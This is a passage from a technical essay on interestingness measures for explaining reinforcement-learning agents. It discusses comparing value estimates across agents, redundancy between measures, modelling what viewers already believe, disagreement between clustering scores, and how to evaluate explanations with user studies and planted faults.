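The analyst can fix this by using limits from the task. Returns in the corridor must be between 0 and 10, and on that scale an estimate of 2 is −0.6 for both robots. In tasks without known limits, the analyst could pool the traces of all the agents and use one range for all of them. Both solutions require that the agents learned from the same rewards and discount factor. They would not work for the Frogger agents, because Fear-water lost 10,000 points for a death where the others lost 200. Its estimates are on a different scale, so only the game's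 own results, such as levels and deaths, allow a fair comparison.

### Counting one fact twice

Many measures largely duplicate one another. Tan and Kumar (2000), in *Interestingness Measures for Association Patterns*, found that several intuitive measures behave much like the correlation coefficient at the levels of support analysts usually encounter. *Clustering Interestingness Measures with Positive Correlation* (2005) recommends dropping any measure that depends strongly on another. For example, one measure always equals lift minus 1, so only lift is needed.

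For the StarCraft II agent, ten of the 13 numbers per timestep were versions of Confidence or Riskiness, which nearly coincide. Dropping one of two highly correlated measures can still lose information. Suppose two measures each take the values 1 and −1 equally often and agree at 99% of timesteps. Their correlation is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so a rule that drops highly correlated measures would remove one of them. But they disagree at 1,600 timesteps in a set of 160,000, and anything the second measure adds is in those timesteps. Sequeira and colleagues kept Riskiness for this sort of reason.

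An analyst can keep both Confidence and Riskiness without letting them dominate. When calculating distances between timesteps, the analyst can average the squared differences within each family of related numbers before adding up the families. Two timesteps that differ by 0.5 on all ten versions of Confidence and Riskiness would then be 0.5 apart instead of 1.58. When searching for unusual moments, the analyst can use the difference between the two measures as a separate measure, because it is near 0 except where they diverge.

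Giving every family the same weight is also a choice. An analyst who wants to know where an agent needs advice may have good reason to give Confidence more weight than Value. The weights should depend on the purpose of the analysis, but in the StarCraft II study they depended on how many unit types the agent could command.

### What surprises one viewer and not another

Incongruity detects moments that the agent didn't expect, but a person watching may have expected them. For example, it rises when the StarCraft II agent receives Banshees, although anyone who knows the scenario expects aircraft after the capture of a Starport. Conversely, a newcomer would have been baffled to see the Frogger agent Fear-water turn back from the river for the hundredth time, but the agent's estimates were probably accurate by then.

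There is good evidence that viewers' beliefs affect what they learn. In the Ms. Pac-Man test by Towers and colleagues, each of the four goals was the right answer equally often. When the explanation described the agent's next action, people chose survival 144 times, eating dots 111 times, losing a life 86 times, and eating energy pills and ghosts 59 times. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe that agents were trying to survive or eat dots. This may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why eating energy pills and ghosts, which is also a sensible goal, came last.

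Saliency maps misled people more consistently. For all four goals, the most common answer was wrong. Towers and colleagues point out that such a map helps only if the parts of the screen the network relies on for a given goal are the same parts people think matter for it.

Background questions poorly predict who will understand an explanation. Prior knowledge of AI and of the game, age, gender and education together accounted for only 22% of the differences in people's accuracy. A method that adapts to viewers therefore needs to represent what they believe about the particular agent as well as their expertise.

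Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein attempt this in a chapter of *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). They object that both importance and entropy, the measures from the Pac-Man and Pong studies, ignore what the viewer already believes. In their model, the viewer knows how the task works but not what the agent gets rewarded for. The method works as follows:

1. Represent the viewer's beliefs as a set of possible reward functions, with the more plausible ones appearing more often.
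2. For each of them, calculate how likely an agent with those rewards would be to take each action. Actions with a higher Q are more likely.
3. Choose demonstrations for which the score below adds up to as much as possible.
4. Update the viewer's beliefs by Bayes' rule, which favours the reward functions that made the demonstrated actions likely.

The score for showing action a in situation s is

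score = P(a | s, true rewards) / average of P(a | s, R),

where the average covers the reward functions R that represent the viewer's beliefs. Suppose an agent turns left at a junction with probability 0.9. A newcomer considers three reward functions, which predict a left turn with probabilities 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. The average is 0.5 and the score is 1.8. For an expert whose reward functions all predict 0.9, the score is 1, so the same clip has nothing to teach. Lift has the same structure, since it also divides a probability by an expected one. The expectation comes from the shop's records in one case and from the viewer in the other.

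The ratio can give high scores to actions the agent hardly ever takes. If the agent takes some action with probability 0.01 and the viewer expects it with probability 0.001, the score is 10, so the method might demonstrate that action. Multiplying the logarithm of the ratio by the action's true probability would correct this. The left turn would then score 0.53 and the rare action 0.02.

In a small grid world with three goals of different value, the simulated viewer's beliefs moved closer to the true rewards after it saw the chosen demonstrations. Choudhury and colleagues have not tested the method on people. The model also assumes that the agent acts more or less sensibly for some set of rewards. If such a viewer saw a robot keep pushing at a shut door, it would conclude that the robot is rewarded for standing there. The method is therefore better suited to conveying an agent's aims than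 its faults.

A simpler way to account for viewers' beliefs is to ask about them. A program could stop each clip just before the chosen moment and ask the viewer to predict what happens next. It could then show more clips like the ones the viewer got wrong, so an expert and a newcomer would soon see different summaries of the same traces.

### When clustering scores disagree

The measures are often only the input to a clustering algorithm, so the analyst also has to choose a score for the clusters. A good score may not mean that the clusters are meaningful. In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandev (2025) trained five agents on CoinRun, a platform game, for a million timesteps each, compressed the screen images that each agent saw into 32 numbers, and scored how well these fell into clusters. Pandev reports that the agent that explored the least sometimes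 scored well, and suspects that its narrow experience produced compact clusters with little meaning.

The evidence for this is weak. The paper gives no figures for the Calinski-Harabasz score, its example of a score on which the agent did well. On both scores with published figures, the agent came last of the five. Its silhouette was 0.28, compared with 0.46 for the best. The study also clustered images, not traces. But the suspected mechanism makes sense, and the repeated Breakout runs may have raised the silhouette in a similar way.

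It is easy to construct a case in which two respectable scores disagree. The Calinski-Harabasz score is

(B / (k − 1)) / (W / (n − k)),

where n is the number of traces and k the number of groups. W adds up the squared distances from each trace to the centre of its group. B adds up the squared distances from each trace's group centre to the centre of all the traces. Take the five traces from the ruler example again, at the points 0, 1, 3, 10 and 12:

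| Groups | Silhouette | Calinski-Harabasz |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 and 10, 12 | 0.79 | 50.5 |
| 0, 1 and 3 and 10, 12 | 0.53 | 46.5 |
| 0, 1 and 3 and 10 and 12 | 0.23 | 78.9 |

The silhouette is highest with two groups, and the Calinski-Harabasz score is highest with four. A trace alone in its group lowers the average silhouette but adds nothing to W, the within-group spread used in the Calinski-Harabasz score.

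Whether an isolated trace is useful depends on what the analyst is looking for. Data miners often consider a pattern interesting because it is peculiar, meaning far from all the others. Sequeira and colleagues had good reason to reject a division that isolated a single trace when describing the StarCraft II agent's typical behaviour. But that trace was perhaps the first one to watch for rare failures, and the paper doesn't say what happened in it.

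Testing the clusters on new traces is better than relying on any score. The analyst could form the clusters from 500 traces, assign each of another 500 to its nearest cluster and check whether the clusters still differ in something the measures didn't include, such as the success rate. Small clusters will often fail this test. Three successes in a cluster of three traces are weak evidence of a strength, because an agent that succeeds half the time has a one in eight chance of succeeding in any three traces.

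### How to tell whether one set of measures is better

*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that researchers have not agreed on how to measure explainability in this field. They also define terms differently. The survey calls an assessment objective if it relies only on outputs such as the agent's actions and rewards, and subjective if it relies on feedback from people. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) call a test with people objective if it records what people can do with an explanation, and subjective if it records only their opinion of it.

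Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers too often declare an explanation successful because people liked it or felt that they understood it. They propose these tests for explanations meant to help with finding faults:

| Test | What the participant does | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| next action | predicts the agent's next action or actions | may be easy to guess, and says little about long tasks |
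| goal | picks the agent's goal from a list | requires training a separate agent for each goal |
| sub-goal | predicts what the agent will try to achieve next | nobody has an agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| counterfactual | identifies a change to the situation that would change the action | finding the smallest such change takes much computation |
| time | answers any of these questions against a clock | the results are very noisy |

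For people who work alongside an agent, they suggest measuring how well the team completes its task, how often its members get in each other's way and how long the work takes. They also recommend a comparison group that receives no explanation, to show how well people do by guessing or relying on their own assumptions.

The Ms. Pac-Man results show why such a group matters. When people were given descriptions of the next action, they recognised the agent whose goal was to survive 46.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. But they chose survival in 36% of all their answers, so a preference for that answer could explain most of their success. Another kind of explanation, a forecast of the agent's rewards, worked well only for the agent whose goal was to lose a life, which people recognised 50.5% of the time. That was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could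 recognise it by the minus sign.

Answer time was as noisy as Gyevnar and Towers expected. For three of the four kinds of explanation, correct and incorrect answers took about equally long. For the fourth, correct answers took longer (p = 0.029), but with four comparisons there is a 19% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 even if answer time is unrelated to correctness.

None of the tests measures whether people can tell under which conditions an agent fails, which interestingness analysis is supposed to help with. The counterfactual test comes closest, since someone who knows that opening the door would change the robot's next move has found a condition, but only for one action in one situation. It would be more suitable to give people a new starting position and ask them whether the agent will succeed, or to plant a fault with a known trigger, as in the ASQ-IT study, and ask them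 to name the trigger.

The 2022 and 2023 papers on interestingness included no user study, so nobody has shown that the seven measures help people more than importance, random clips or a table of success rates. Sequeira and colleagues reasonably describe their experiments as a necessary first step towards identifying what kinds of insight the measures can give. The framework is meant for agent designers who are experts in reinforcement learning, so a study with paid participants recruited online would not show whether it helps its intended users.

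A useful comparison would give every group the same traces and the same viewing time, and vary only how the clips were chosen. It would need several kinds of fault, because a single fault might suit one measure, as the triggers in the ASQ-IT study suited its menus. It would also need many more people than the 13 in that study. If 50% of people shown random clips find the trigger and 70% of people shown better clips do, each group needs about 93 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

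An analyst could do some of this work without viewers, by planting 20 faults in copies of an agent and checking how many of them each measure places among its most extreme 1% of timesteps. Suppose Confidence exposes 12 faults, Riskiness exposes the same 12, and the gap between V and the actual return exposes six, five of which Confidence missed. Confidence and the gap together expose 17 faults, and Riskiness adds none. The 1% limit is needed because a measure that flagged every timestep would expose all 20 faults without saving any time.

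The list of candidate measures should stay open. In the Frogger paper, Sequeira and Gervasio do not claim that their list is "complete or definitive", and they write that others may define further aspects of an agent's behaviour or use different formulas for the same concepts. They have since replaced most of the formulas themselves. With a shared collection of faulty agents, anyone who proposes a new measure could show which faults it exposes that existing measures miss.
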